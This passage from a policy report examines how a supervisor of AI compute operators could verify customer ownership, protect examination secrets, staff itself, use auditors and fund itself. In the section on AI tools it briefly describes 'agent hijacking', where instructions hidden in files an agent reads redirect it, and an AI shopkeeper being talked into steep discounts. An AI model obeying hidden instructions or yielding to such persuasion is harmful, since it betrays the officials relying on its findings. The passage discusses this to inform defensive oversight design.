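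Ownership is the hardest part to check. A customer registered in Singapore might belong to a holding company elsewhere, which in turn belongs to a listed company headquartered in China. A due diligence rule that took effect in 2018 required American banks to identify each person who owned at least 25 percent of a company, and one person who controlled it. The listed company may have no shareholder that large, so a check modeled on that rule might record no major owner. But American export controls depend on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued in May 2026, confirmed that a subsidiary outside China needs a license if its ultimate parent is based there. The examiner would have to trace ownership to the ultimate parent, using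 company registers, filings and sometimes sources in other languages.

A reseller buys computing time and sells it to customers the operator may never meet. The examiner would check whether the contract requires the reseller to screen its customers and lets the operator inspect the results. She would also compare the hours the reseller bought with the hours it reported selling. The difference might be time the reseller used itself or failed to sell, or time it sold to customers it had not disclosed. Bank examiners face a similar problem when one bank handles payments for another bank's customers.

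To test the alerts, the examiner would take a sample of closed ones and look for the evidence behind each decision. Many alerts are false, because people share names with those on sanctions lists and honest customers sometimes increase their use quickly. If staff closed hundreds of alerts within seconds and gave the same one-sentence explanation for each, they may have been clearing a backlog without reading it, or software may have produced hundreds of duplicates. She would also look for missing alerts by finding customers whose use had jumped in the scheduler's records and checking whether the operator's system had flagged them.

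### How this differs from an anti-money-laundering examination

Most of this work resembles an anti-money-laundering examination, in which bank examiners review the bank's own risk assessment, sample its customer files and test whether staff handled alerts reasonably. They also check whether the bank reported suspicious transactions to the Treasury, as the law requires. Compute operators have no general duty to report suspicious jobs, so unless a new law created one, a compute supervisor would have no reporting requirement to check their decisions against.

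Banks also know more than compute operators about what their customers are doing. A bank can see that a customer sent $2 million to a particular company and can ask why, while an operator sees only that the customer used two million accelerator-hours. The operator's screening therefore depends more on who the customer is, and a mistake about ownership is harder to correct later by watching the account.

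### US identity rules for cloud customers

The United States has no general rule requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers of rented computing infrastructure to run identification programs for foreign customers. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that the proposal also covered the providers' foreign resellers. It carried out executive orders from January 2021 and October 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024). President Trump later revoked the October 2023 order. The AGORA database of AI laws lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and public sources show no final version by December 2026.

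Export controls now require some of the same checks for a narrower purpose. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows certain chips to be exported to China only if, among other conditions, the recipient conducts "rigorous" customer screening to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

A broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to overseas data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. Data centers and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including who owns them directly or indirectly, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts on online shops and social media.

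The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance," according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of calculations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. A GPU like those at Abilene scores about 5,000 × 8 = 40,000, so 300 of them, or just over four racks, reach the limit. The rule adds together the performance of data centers that share work over a network, so an examiner would need the network map as well as the customer files.

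Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license, and the public can comment until January 19. Neither this rule nor the 2024 proposal would require an operator in Texas to verify the identity of an American startup. A compute supervisor would need new legal authority to make operators screen every large customer.

### Protecting secrets

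These examinations would give officials information that competitors and foreign governments would want. A list of jobs could reveal when an AI laboratory began training its next model and how large the model might be. A network map could help an intruder. Federal law makes it a crime for government employees to disclose trade secrets without authority, but the law does not stop someone from breaking into the agency's computers.

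Bank supervisors have changed how they handle this risk. On July 16, 2026, more than a year after the OCC told Congress about a breach of its own systems, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC issued a joint statement on "highly sensitive information," according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026). This information includes network diagrams, detailed results of tests in which experts try to break into a bank's systems, and technical details of weaknesses, according to Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials* (2026).

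Bank managers identify the documents they consider highly sensitive, and the agencies decide whether these need extra protection. Examiners may then read them at the bank or on the bank's systems, or accept redacted or summarized versions. The agencies keep access to the documents throughout the examination, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026), so the policy restricts copying more than access. It also applies to small community banks, according to the OCC's *Joint Statement on Identifying and Handling Highly Sensitive Information During Examinations* (2026).

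The agencies also promise to tell banks about a serious breach within 72 hours. According to the Federal Reserve's announcement, that period starts when the breach is discovered, but in Orrick's account it starts only once the agency has good reason to believe a breach occurred and knows which banks it affected, which could be much later.

A compute supervisor would need at least these protections, because network diagrams and customer records would be central to its work. Examiners could read job records on the operator's premises and take away only totals, with code numbers in place of customers' names. But an examiner who keeps no copy cannot easily prove later what a record said. The examiner could therefore keep a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short string of characters calculated from its contents. Changing even one entry in the file would change the fingerprint. The operator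 would have to preserve the original, and the examiner could check it against the fingerprint at the next visit.

Examiners could do only some of their work with anonymous data. Under one idea that Belfield describes, an auditor would send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answered late might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn nothing about the job's content. But nobody can trace the owner of an anonymous customer, so a few examiners would have to see real names. The supervisor could show the names only to the people examining customer screening and record every file they opened.

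### Who could do each task

| Task | Who could do it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing purchases and sampling serial numbers | Bank examiners with brief training, and a technician to identify parts | Misses undeclared sites |
| Estimating accelerators from power | Electrical or data-center engineers | Wide error range |
| Checking the network map | Network engineers | Designs differ between operators |
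| Testing whether job records are complete | Engineers who have run a scheduler | Customers may run their own schedulers |
| Totaling hours and comparing them with bills | Bank examiners who can work with large data sets | Depends on complete job records |
| Checking customer files, owners and alerts | Anti-money-laundering examiners | Foreign ownership records may be poor |
| Identifying training runs from patterns of use | Machine learning engineers | Software untested against disguise |
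| Measuring a run's calculations on the chip itself | Nobody yet | No working prototype designed for the purpose |

The last task matters because the other checks all depend to some extent on records or equipment that the operator controls. Existing chips count their calculations, but the counters were designed for finding faults, and an operator can access them through the chip's control software. Ansari considers the counters useful with cooperative companies but weak against dishonest ones. He cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. On that schedule, a supervisor could not rely on them until the early 2030s.

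In the meantime, examiners can make false records harder to maintain by comparing sources that different people control. An operator that left a hall of accelerators out of its inventory would also have to explain the hall's power use, its network connections and the manufacturer's sales records. The supervisor would need engineers most at the first examination of each cluster, when nobody outside the company understands how its systems work together. Bank examiners could repeat much of the sampling and arithmetic in later years, until the operator changed its scheduler or installed a new generation of chips.

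## Where compute examiners could come from: a worked staffing plan

A compute supervisor would need engineers who have run clusters, examiners who can test records, and specialists who can trace a company's owners. It would need most of them before it could train any itself. Three public bodies have recently hired AI specialists, though for other work, and their experience shows how quickly a government can hire such people and what obstacles it faces.

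### The staffing record of the AI institutes

The UK AI Security Institute has the strongest record. The government announced it in November 2023, and by May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, so its total is probably higher. Many recruits turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages for what some call a "tour of duty" in government. The institute has £360 million in public funding, and in October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

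Special hiring rules helped the institute recruit. British departments must normally fill civil service jobs through open competition. The commission that enforces this let the institute's parent department make more exceptions than usual, after the institute had improved its processes and reporting. In return, the public can see every exception the commission approves at senior grades, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). A compute supervisor could likewise ask for faster hiring in exchange for disclosure.

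Other civil service rules still cause problems. According to the AI Security Institute, many jobs require security vetting, for which candidates usually need at least two years of recent residence in Britain, or ten for the highest level. Rigid promotion structures can also frustrate staff, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. In *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, the institute advertised for a manager to work on retention and "non-standard" rewards. Its careers page has at least once listed no technical vacancies, but in September 2026 it was taking applications for a team that attacks the safeguards on AI models, according to its *Misuse Red Team*. An interim director led the institute in May, and by November it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security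 Institute* (2026).

The American center, CAISI, is smaller and much less stable. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff, which suggests the center has a few dozen people. Congress gives the center $10 million a year, and a loan from a government technology fund raised its 2026 budget to about $15 million. The think tank IFP estimates the center needs at least $84 million a year for the tasks the administration has given it. FedScoop (2026) reported that the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January 2026 that the center could use more resources.

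In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. By November the center had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and was reporting informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear the White House could soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others think closeness to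 the president could bring it more money. None of the center's six teams was hiring at the end of September (NIST, *Careers at CAISSI*).

Burns's removal shows a risk for a compute supervisor, which would also have to hire from the companies it examines. An engineer who leaves a laboratory for the government gives up a lot of money, and may then lose the new job because of where she used to work. A law that set out the supervisor's duties and protected its technical staff from dismissal without cause would reduce that risk, but CAISI has no such law.

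The European Commission's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, close to its goal of 140, according to Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*. But only two of its six units are likely to enforce the rules on AI agents. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for AI models wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone and 200 for the AI Act as a whole. Gardhouse and colleagues blame the shortfall on slow hiring procedures, pressure to balance the number of staff from each member state, and low pay. National governments are also competing for the same specialists, and a German draft law called for 100 posts.

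Public sources give no departure rate for any of the three bodies. The British institute took about two and a half years to reach roughly 100 people, even with ample money, special hiring powers and research that specialists want to do. A compute supervisor offering routine inspection work would probably need at least as long.

### Comparing the sources of recruits

The table compares seven sources of examiners. The times are rough judgments of how long each source would take to provide someone who can do useful work under an experienced leader.

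| Source | Time | Main strength | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank IT examiners | Months | Examining systems and defending findings | Few ties to operators, but their agencies will want them back |
| Cluster and data-center engineers | Months | Accelerators, networks, power and schedulers | Old colleagues, company shares and future jobs |
| National laboratory staff | Months | Very large computers and sensitive work | Laboratories' partnerships with AI and chip companies |
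| Fixed-term hires | Months | Current industry practice | They will soon need another job |
| Industry secondees | Weeks | Detailed knowledge of one company | The company still employs them |
| Contractors | Weeks | Rare skills for short tasks | Other clients |
| Outside auditors | Weeks to months | Independent testing methods | The company usually chooses and pays them |

Bank IT examiners would make the best early team leaders, because they know how to plan an examination and stand by a finding when a company disputes it. Their own agencies are short of them, so the supervisor could borrow a handful for a year or two and use them mainly to train others.

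Engineers from cloud companies and AI laboratories know the machines best. The supervisor could recruit them faster with direct-hire authority. An agency with a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need can use this authority to hire any qualified applicant after public notice, without the usual ranking of candidates (Office of Personnel Management, *Direct Hire Authority*). In January 2024, OPM gave agencies this authority for certain AI jobs and also allowed temporary appointments, GovExec (2024) reported. Faster hiring does not raise the salary, though, and federal pay scales stop at around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*.

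Company shares are another obstacle, because an examiner should not own part of a company she examines. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023, and in May 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Few engineers would give up as much as Hogarth did, but many would have to forfeit shares they had not yet earned and sell the rest. American tax law reduces the cost by letting officials who must sell shares defer the tax if they reinvest in government bonds or diversified funds.

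National laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers, and many of their staff have security clearances. These staff would adapt quickly to commercial clusters, but more slowly to customer screening. Contractors operate most of the laboratories, so staff who moved to the General Schedule could take a pay cut. Borrowing them avoids this, because the laboratory keeps paying them and the supervisor reimburses the laboratory. The Department of Energy, which owns most of the laboratories, has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, according to Transformer. The supervisor would therefore have to check whether a borrowed engineer had worked with an operator she was about to examine.

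A fixed term of two to four years may appeal to engineers who do not want a government career. In December 2025, the US government set out to hire about 1,000 engineers through a program called Tech Force. Apple, Google, Nvidia and other companies pledged to consider its alumni for jobs, according to Allwork.Space's *U.S. Government Moves To Hire 1000 Engineers To Power AI Projects* (2025). Such pledges make joining less risky, but a compute supervisor should not accept one from Google, whose clusters it would examine. Fixed terms also suit a three-year training program badly, because an engineer on a three-year term would leave just as she qualified.

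A secondee works for the supervisor while still employed by a company she expects to return to. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* has listed guest researcher arrangements among the ways to work with CAISI. Such an arrangement may suit joint research, but in an examination a secondee could learn a competitor's plans and would have little reason to embarrass her employer. She could safely teach classes or help design tests, as long as she saw no operator's confidential records.

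Contractors are useful for narrow jobs, such as calibrating a power meter or translating foreign ownership records. An official should still decide what the results mean. The supervisor would also need a list of each contractor's other clients, because a firm that advises operators could lose business over a harsh report.

### Outside auditors as an alternative

Instead of hiring its own examiners, a government could require compute operators to hire private auditors. American policy has moved in this direction for AI developers. Under the voluntary accord of September 2026, six companies are due to hire outside auditors by December 31.

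The companies will probably choose their auditors before anyone has decided what a good audit must cover. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027. In early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies' compliance, according to ABC News. The task force behind the accord has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). One of its leaders, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

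Auditors can start work without waiting for a legislature to create an agency, and they can pay more than the government does. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models can carry out dangerous tasks on their own, has about 30 staff and offers research engineers $200,000 to $340,000, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. The EU AI Office pays $52,000 to $109,000 for senior technical roles. One firm could also audit the same operator for several governments, which would spare the operator repeated visits.

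However, auditors would be hired from the same small pool of engineers as the supervisor's staff. If each of the six companies wanted a team of ten, they would need 60 people, twice the staff of METR. The accord also concerns the safety of AI models, so its auditors may never count accelerators or trace who owns a customer.

An auditor also checks only what its contract covers. KPMG approved Silicon Valley Bank's accounts about two weeks before the bank failed. The accounts followed the rules, even though the bank was insolvent at market prices. A bank examiner is supposed to ask, more broadly, whether the bank is safe, though Silicon Valley Bank's examiners did not press hard enough either.

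The most common objection is that a company can replace an auditor who finds too much. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and her coauthors tested a remedy with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported far fewer false readings below the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most, and measuring smoke is simpler than judging a cluster. It is still good evidence that auditors' honesty depends on who selects, pays and checks them.

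The Next Web reported that in October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The argument against licensing is that the field is young, so a licensing test could exclude good newcomers or lock in poor methods. But without licensing, the government has no simple way to bar an evaluator that routinely overlooks problems.

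The other draft, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI license and oversee auditors. Developers of the most advanced models would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations, according to Transformer. As of July 2026 nobody had introduced the bill, though Congress might revive parts of it. Licensing lets the government remove bad auditors, but it does not make developers fix the problems that auditors find. Getting problems fixed was also the weak point at several failed banks.

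For compute operators, combining the two approaches looks better than using either alone. Licensed auditors could count hardware and reconcile job records at ordinary sites. The supervisor would assign the auditors, set their fees, receive their reports at the same time as the operator, and send its own examiners to repeat a random share of the work. It would need fewer examiners, but they would have to be good enough to catch a competent auditor's mistakes. Its own staff should handle customer screening and the largest clusters, because those involve the most sensitive records and require the most judgment.

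### What AI tools could take over

AI agents can already do much of the routine work on records. They can write and run the code that matches job records to bills, compare a database with its backups, and search months of power readings for machines that were busy without a recorded job. They can also read thousands of contracts and customer files, translate foreign company filings and draft questions for the operator. An engineer would then spend her time investigating discrepancies instead of looking for them.

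Agents are less useful when the evidence is physical or the operator controls it. An agent can compare serial numbers with purchase records, but a person has to go into the hall and read the labels. If an operator has left jobs out of every file it supplies, an agent will not find them by reading those files more carefully.

The operator may also try to mislead the tool. CAISSI's security team studies "agent hijacking," in which instructions hidden in the material an agent reads change its behavior. A customer file could contain such instructions in text a person would never notice. Even ordinary persuasion has worked. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that in 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and employees talked it into steep discounts. An improved version did much better at Anthropic but lost more than $1,000 at The Wall Street Journal's offices. Models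 have advanced a good deal since then, but a company hiding a training run would also try much harder than those employees did.

The best tools come from companies that the supervisor would examine or whose models run on the clusters. Sending one laboratory's job records to another laboratory's model could reveal secrets to a competitor, so the supervisor would have to run the model on its own secure machines. It should also check important results with a model from a different company.

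An official can test an AI tool's work by sampling it. Suppose a tool reviews 20,000 alerts about customers and clears them all. An examiner picks 300 at random, reviews them herself and finds no mistakes. She can then be about 95 percent confident that the tool was wrong on fewer than 1 percent of the alerts. But that could still mean nearly 200 mistakes, and one of them could involve an important customer, so she should also review every alert about the largest customers herself.

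However good the tools are, an accountable official must demand the records, hear the operator's side, decide whether a problem amounts to a violation, and defend that decision before a judge. The operator is entitled to know who made the finding and why. To be accountable, the official needs enough time and skill to reject the software's findings rather than sign whatever it produces.

Staff cuts can take away that time. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency that adopts AI because it is short-staffed may also lack the people to check the results.

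### An illustrative plan for ten operators

Every input in this table is an assumption, chosen to show how the calculation works. None is a forecast.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Licensed operators | 10 |
| Sites | 80 |
| Resident teams at the largest operators | 4 teams of 6 |
| Site visits | 2 per site a year, by 4 people for 10 days each |
| Reviews of customer screening | 2,400 working days a year |
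| Working days per examiner | 200 a year |
| Departures | 15% of examiners a year |
| Training | 3 years |
| Support staff | 34, or one for every two examiners |
| Full cost per person | $350,000 or $700,000 a year |

The resident teams need 4 × 6 = 24 examiners. The other two groups follow from the working days:

site visits: 80 × 2 × 4 × 10 = 6,400 days, and 6,400 ÷ 200 = 32 examiners

screening: 2,400 ÷ 200 = 12 examiners

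That makes 68 examiners. About ten leave each year (68 × 0.15), and training takes three years, so the supervisor needs about 30 trainees at any time. Another 34 support staff, including lawyers, security specialists and people who run the computer systems, bring the total to 132. They cost $46.2 million a year at $350,000 each and $92.4 million at $700,000.

A body this size would be about as large as the EU AI Office was in late 2025. The lower cost is less than the roughly $55 million a year that one bank with $1 trillion in assets pays the OCC. The higher cost is close to IFP's estimate of what CAISI needs. CAISI's current $10 million would pay for 28 people at the lower rate.

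The lower rate, $350,000 per employee, is probably too low. In fiscal 2025 the OCC spent about $373,000 per full-time employee, counting everything from salaries to rent, and about three-quarters of its spending went to pay and benefits. At the same ratio, $350,000 leaves about $260,000 for pay and benefits, which would cover a bank examiner. A rate of $700,000 leaves about $525,000, which could match an engineer's salary at a laboratory but not the stock.

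Only some of the staff need to be paid as engineers. Suppose each resident team has three engineers, a data analyst, a screening specialist and a leader with examination experience. Suppose also that the 32 site examiners form eight traveling teams, each with two engineers, an examiner of records and a leader. The supervisor would then need 28 engineers among its 68 examiners, and about 12 among its 30 trainees. If those 40 people cost $700,000 each and the other 92 staff cost $350,000 each, the total is $60.2 million. Paying only the engineers more adds $14 million to the lower estimate, while doubling the cost of everyone would add $46.2 million.

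### Which assumptions matter most

Each row of the next table changes only one thing, except the row on AI tools, which changes two. Examiner numbers are rounded up, and trainee and support staff numbers are rounded down.

| Change | Examiners | Total staff | Yearly cost at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 132 | $46.2 million |
| Resident teams at all 10 operators | 104 | 202 | $70.7 million |
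| 160 sites instead of 80 | 100 | 195 | $68.3 million |
| 15 days per person on each visit instead of 10 | 84 | 163 | $57.1 million |
| One visit per site a year instead of two | 52 | 101 | $35.4 million |
| 30% departures instead of 15% | 68 | 163 | $57.1 million |
| One year of training instead of three | 68 | 112 | $39.2 million |
| AI tools halve screening time and cut visits to 7 days | 53 | 102 | $35.7 million |
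| Auditors make the site visits and examiners repeat a tenth | 40 | 78 | $27.3 million, plus the auditors' fees |

The cost per person matters most, since doubling it doubles the budget. The numbers of resident teams and sites come next. Each additional examiner adds almost one trainee or support worker, so small changes in the workload have large effects on the total.

The ten-day visit is the weakest assumption. Each traveling team makes 20 ten-day visits a year, which fills its 200 working days, so the ten days must also cover preparation, writing the report and checking on earlier findings. A bank examination can take six to twelve weeks. A well-run site with standard equipment might take less than ten days on a second visit, but the first examination of a new cluster would almost certainly take more. The supervisor could visit small, stable sites once a year and use the time saved for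 longer visits to large or newly built ones.

Six people is also a small resident team, less than half the size of the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest bank holding companies in 2014, though those teams covered a much wider range of business. If a team of six has three engineers and one leaves, it loses a third of its technical staff until someone replaces her.

The departure rate is a guess based on the 15.4 percent turnover among FDIC examiners with two years' training. AI companies could easily push it higher. Doubling the rate would raise the cost by less than a quarter, but it would do more harm than the added cost alone, because about 20 of the 68 examiners would be new each year and few would have seen the same cluster twice.

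Using auditors would shift much of the cost from the supervisor to the operators, who would pay the auditors' fees. The total saving would be smaller than the supervisor's, because auditors would need about as many days at the sites as government examiners would. The stronger reason to use auditors is that they might be available sooner.

### A shorter path to a commission

The plan describes a supervisor that is already running. A new one could shorten the three-year wait for its first commissioned examiners by giving experienced recruits a different program, since they already know part of the job. An engineer who has run clusters for five years needs to learn how to gather evidence and write findings, while a bank examiner already knows how to do that but needs to learn about the machines.

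One possible program would take a year and admit only people with at least five years' experience in cluster engineering, data centers, bank examination or financial crime:

- **Months 1 and 2:** Recruits from different professions take classes together and examine a small practice cluster. Instructors have planted faults in it, such as missing accelerators, deleted job records and a customer with a hidden owner.
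- **Months 3 to 9:** Each recruit joins three real examinations, at two or more operators, and drafts the findings in her own specialty.
- **Months 10 to 12:** She runs a practice examination, then defends her findings in writing and in person before assessors who do not manage her team.

Those who pass would receive a limited commission, which would let them sign findings in their specialty but not lead an examination. They could lead one after a second year and a successful examination under observation. Until then, borrowed bank examiners would lead the teams. Graduates without experience would still take about three years, and the supervisor should train a few every year so that it does not depend entirely on hiring from the industry.

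If all its recruits took the one-year program, the supervisor would need about 10 trainees at a time instead of 30 and would save $7 million a year at the lower cost per person. Experienced engineers earn more than graduates, so the saving would be smaller. The larger benefit is that the supervisor could issue findings from its own technical staff after a year. A hiring freeze would also reduce the number of newly qualified specialists within about a year, when the officials who ordered it would probably still be in office.

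Managers with vacancies may pass people who are not ready, as may have happened at the CFPB. Independent assessors and a public record of how many recruits pass would help. The supervisor could also have experienced examiners repeat a few of each new specialist's checks during the specialist's first year. Commissions in technical subjects should expire after two or three years unless the examiner passes a test on current equipment, because someone who learned on one generation of accelerators may not know what to look for in the next.

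## Does funding by the industry weaken independence?

The supervisor in the ten-operator plan costs $46.2 million a year, and a legislature would probably want the operators to pay for it. Critics of industry funding argue that a supervisor is lenient with the firms whose money it needs.

### The argument from fees to leniency

The argument has four steps:

1. The supervisor's budget depends on the firms that pay its fees.
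2. Those firms can reduce its income, either by leaving or by lobbying for lower fees.
3. Its officials want to protect the budget.
4. They therefore become more lenient toward firms that pay a lot.

GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) lists funding by fees among the conditions that can lead to capture, along with the revolving door, political pressure and reliance on firms for information. GAO's *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019), a short article on the same audit, describes the risk as pressure to attract and retain banks and their fees. GAO took this risk from earlier research and did not test whether the OCC was more lenient with the banks that paid it the most. It found that the OCC considered only the tone of its press coverage and how often examiners rotated between banks when assessing its own risk of capture.

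One objection to the view that industry funding weakens independence is that the fees are compulsory. A bank that dislikes its examiner still owes its assessment, whereas a company can replace its auditor. If a thousand banks paid similar amounts, none of them would matter much to the budget. The objection is weaker where a few firms pay most of the cost or where a firm can change supervisors.

American banks can change supervisors by changing their charter, and a national bank that switches to a state charter stops paying the OCC. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) cites Countrywide, a large mortgage lender that moved to the OTS in 2007, after the OCC had been looking more closely at its property appraisals and the Federal Reserve had criticized a risky type of mortgage. But changing supervisors takes time and money, and the researchers saw few such moves among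 the banks they studied.

Lobbying is open to more firms. Igan and Lambert (2019) reviewed recent research in *Bank Lobbying* and found it broadly consistent with regulatory capture. But firms can lobby over an appropriation as easily as over a fee. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept their supervisor small by lobbying Congress, which controlled its spending.

It is also unclear how much officials care about the budget. An examiner's salary doesn't depend on what the bank she examines pays in fees, so mainly agency heads have a reason to care, and some of them want a smaller agency. The OCC has cut its fees and staff since 2025. But it also hoped lower fees would attract new banks, so an agency can compete for fee-paying banks even while it shrinks.

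An official who wants to protect the budget may also have reasons to be strict. The OCC charges banks with poor ratings more, and a bank that fails stops paying. But a failure is uncertain and may come years later, while a bank can threaten to switch supervisors now. An agency head who expects to serve only a few years may care more about that threat than about the risk of failure.

### Political dependence

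Replacing fees with appropriations would make the supervisor depend on politicians instead, which can also cause leniency. *Political Incentives for Regulatory Forbearance*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of California San Diego, compares state-chartered banks across states and with federally chartered banks in the same state. Where a political appointee led the state's supervisory agency, state-chartered banks paid more to borrow and to raise money from shareholders. The dissertation attributes this to investors trusting the supervision less. The extra cost grew as an election for governor approached, and these banks were disproportionately likely to fail just after one, possibly because officials had put off closing them.

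This evidence concerns who appoints a supervisor's head, not who pays for its staff. A supervisor can have a political head and still be funded by fees, as the OCC is. Agarwal and colleagues looked at funding more directly. State examiners seemed more lenient where the legislature had a say in their department's funding, but the effect disappeared once they accounted for other differences between states. There is therefore no strong statistical evidence that appropriations make bank examiners either stricter or more lenient.

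### State and federal examiners at the same banks

To isolate the effect of fees, researchers need fees that vary for reasons unrelated to a bank's condition. *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) examined how funding affects bank supervisors' incentives. The 2017 version cited in *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* was still a working paper, and one working paper is not enough to settle the question.

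Researchers would struggle to use the OCC's recent fee cuts to test whether fees make examiners more lenient. If fees do, the OCC's examiners should have become stricter after 2025, when each bank's payment mattered less. But the OCC was losing a fifth of its staff at about the same time and later limited what examiners may criticize, and either change could also have affected how strict they were.

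The best evidence on differences between supervisors comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who compare the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Under a 1994 law, the two groups alternate every 12 or 18 months at many state-chartered banks. The schedule does not depend on a bank's condition, so neither group should systematically arrive when banks are in worse shape. Only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination took part in the rotation.

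| Rating changes | By federal examiners | By state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrades where the Federal Reserve alternated with a state | 73% | 27% |
| Downgrades where the FDIC alternated with a state | 60% | 40% |
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| All upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Agarwal and colleagues describe federal examiners as downgrading banks almost twice as often as state examiners. The ratio works out to about 1.6 in the combined figures and about 2.7 in those for the Federal Reserve alone. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examiners, but their lending did not grow more slowly.

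State examiners' leniency seems to have been harmful. The gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states where more banks failed. A bank with a gap one standard deviation wider was 40 percent more likely to later become a "problem bank," one rated 4 or 5. These links may not be causal.

State banking departments get most of their funding from fees, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge nothing for these examinations, so the results are consistent with fees causing leniency. But state and federal agencies differ in many other ways, and the study had no data on what each bank paid. It used bank size instead, since larger banks pay higher fees. State examiners' leniency relative to federal examiners was about 30 percent greater for each standard deviation increase in bank size. Larger banks also employ more local people, can leave more easily and are harder to understand,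 and any of these differences could explain the result.

Other factors had clearer effects. When a state's unemployment rate rose by one standard deviation, its examiners became about 50 percent more lenient relative to federal ones, presumably because they worried about local jobs and credit. Examiners in states that spent less on training were also more lenient. The study is strong evidence that leniency depends on who examines a bank, but weak evidence that the examiner's source of funding affects it.

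*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses the same rotation to study the effects of strict supervision. It finds that supervisors anticipate most bank failures with high accuracy. Ignorance therefore probably doesn't explain most inaction at failing banks. Bad incentives might, though they need not come from fees. *Bank Supervision* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2021), a broader review, concludes that recent research suggests capture may not play a large role in the United States and Europe. Hirtle and Kovner both worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which is itself a supervisor.

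### Washington Mutual and its supervisor

Critics of fees most readily cite the OTS's gentle treatment of Washington Mutual, which supplied 12 to 15 percent of the agency's budget from 2005 to 2008. OTS examiners criticized the bank's lending standards year after year, but the agency took no enforcement action on those criticisms until 2008, the year the bank failed. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the OTS kept the bank's rating at 2 until February 2008 and then lowered it to 3. The downgrade came seven months before the failure, earlier than Henderson and Tung's account suggests.

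Senior officials sometimes overruled their staff. When an OTS policy official objected to loans made without any information on the borrower's income or assets, the regional office dismissed him as a "lone ranger." The agency also resisted tighter guidance on risky mortgages, using the bank's own figures on the business it would lose. In 2006 the OTS kept the FDIC from joining an examination of the bank and denied the FDIC's examiner access to data.

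In a 2007 email, OTS director John Reich called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent." In *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, Levin (2010) gave this as part of the explanation for the agency's reluctance to act, and said the bank's fees "may be" another part. Reich denied feeling beholden to the bank.

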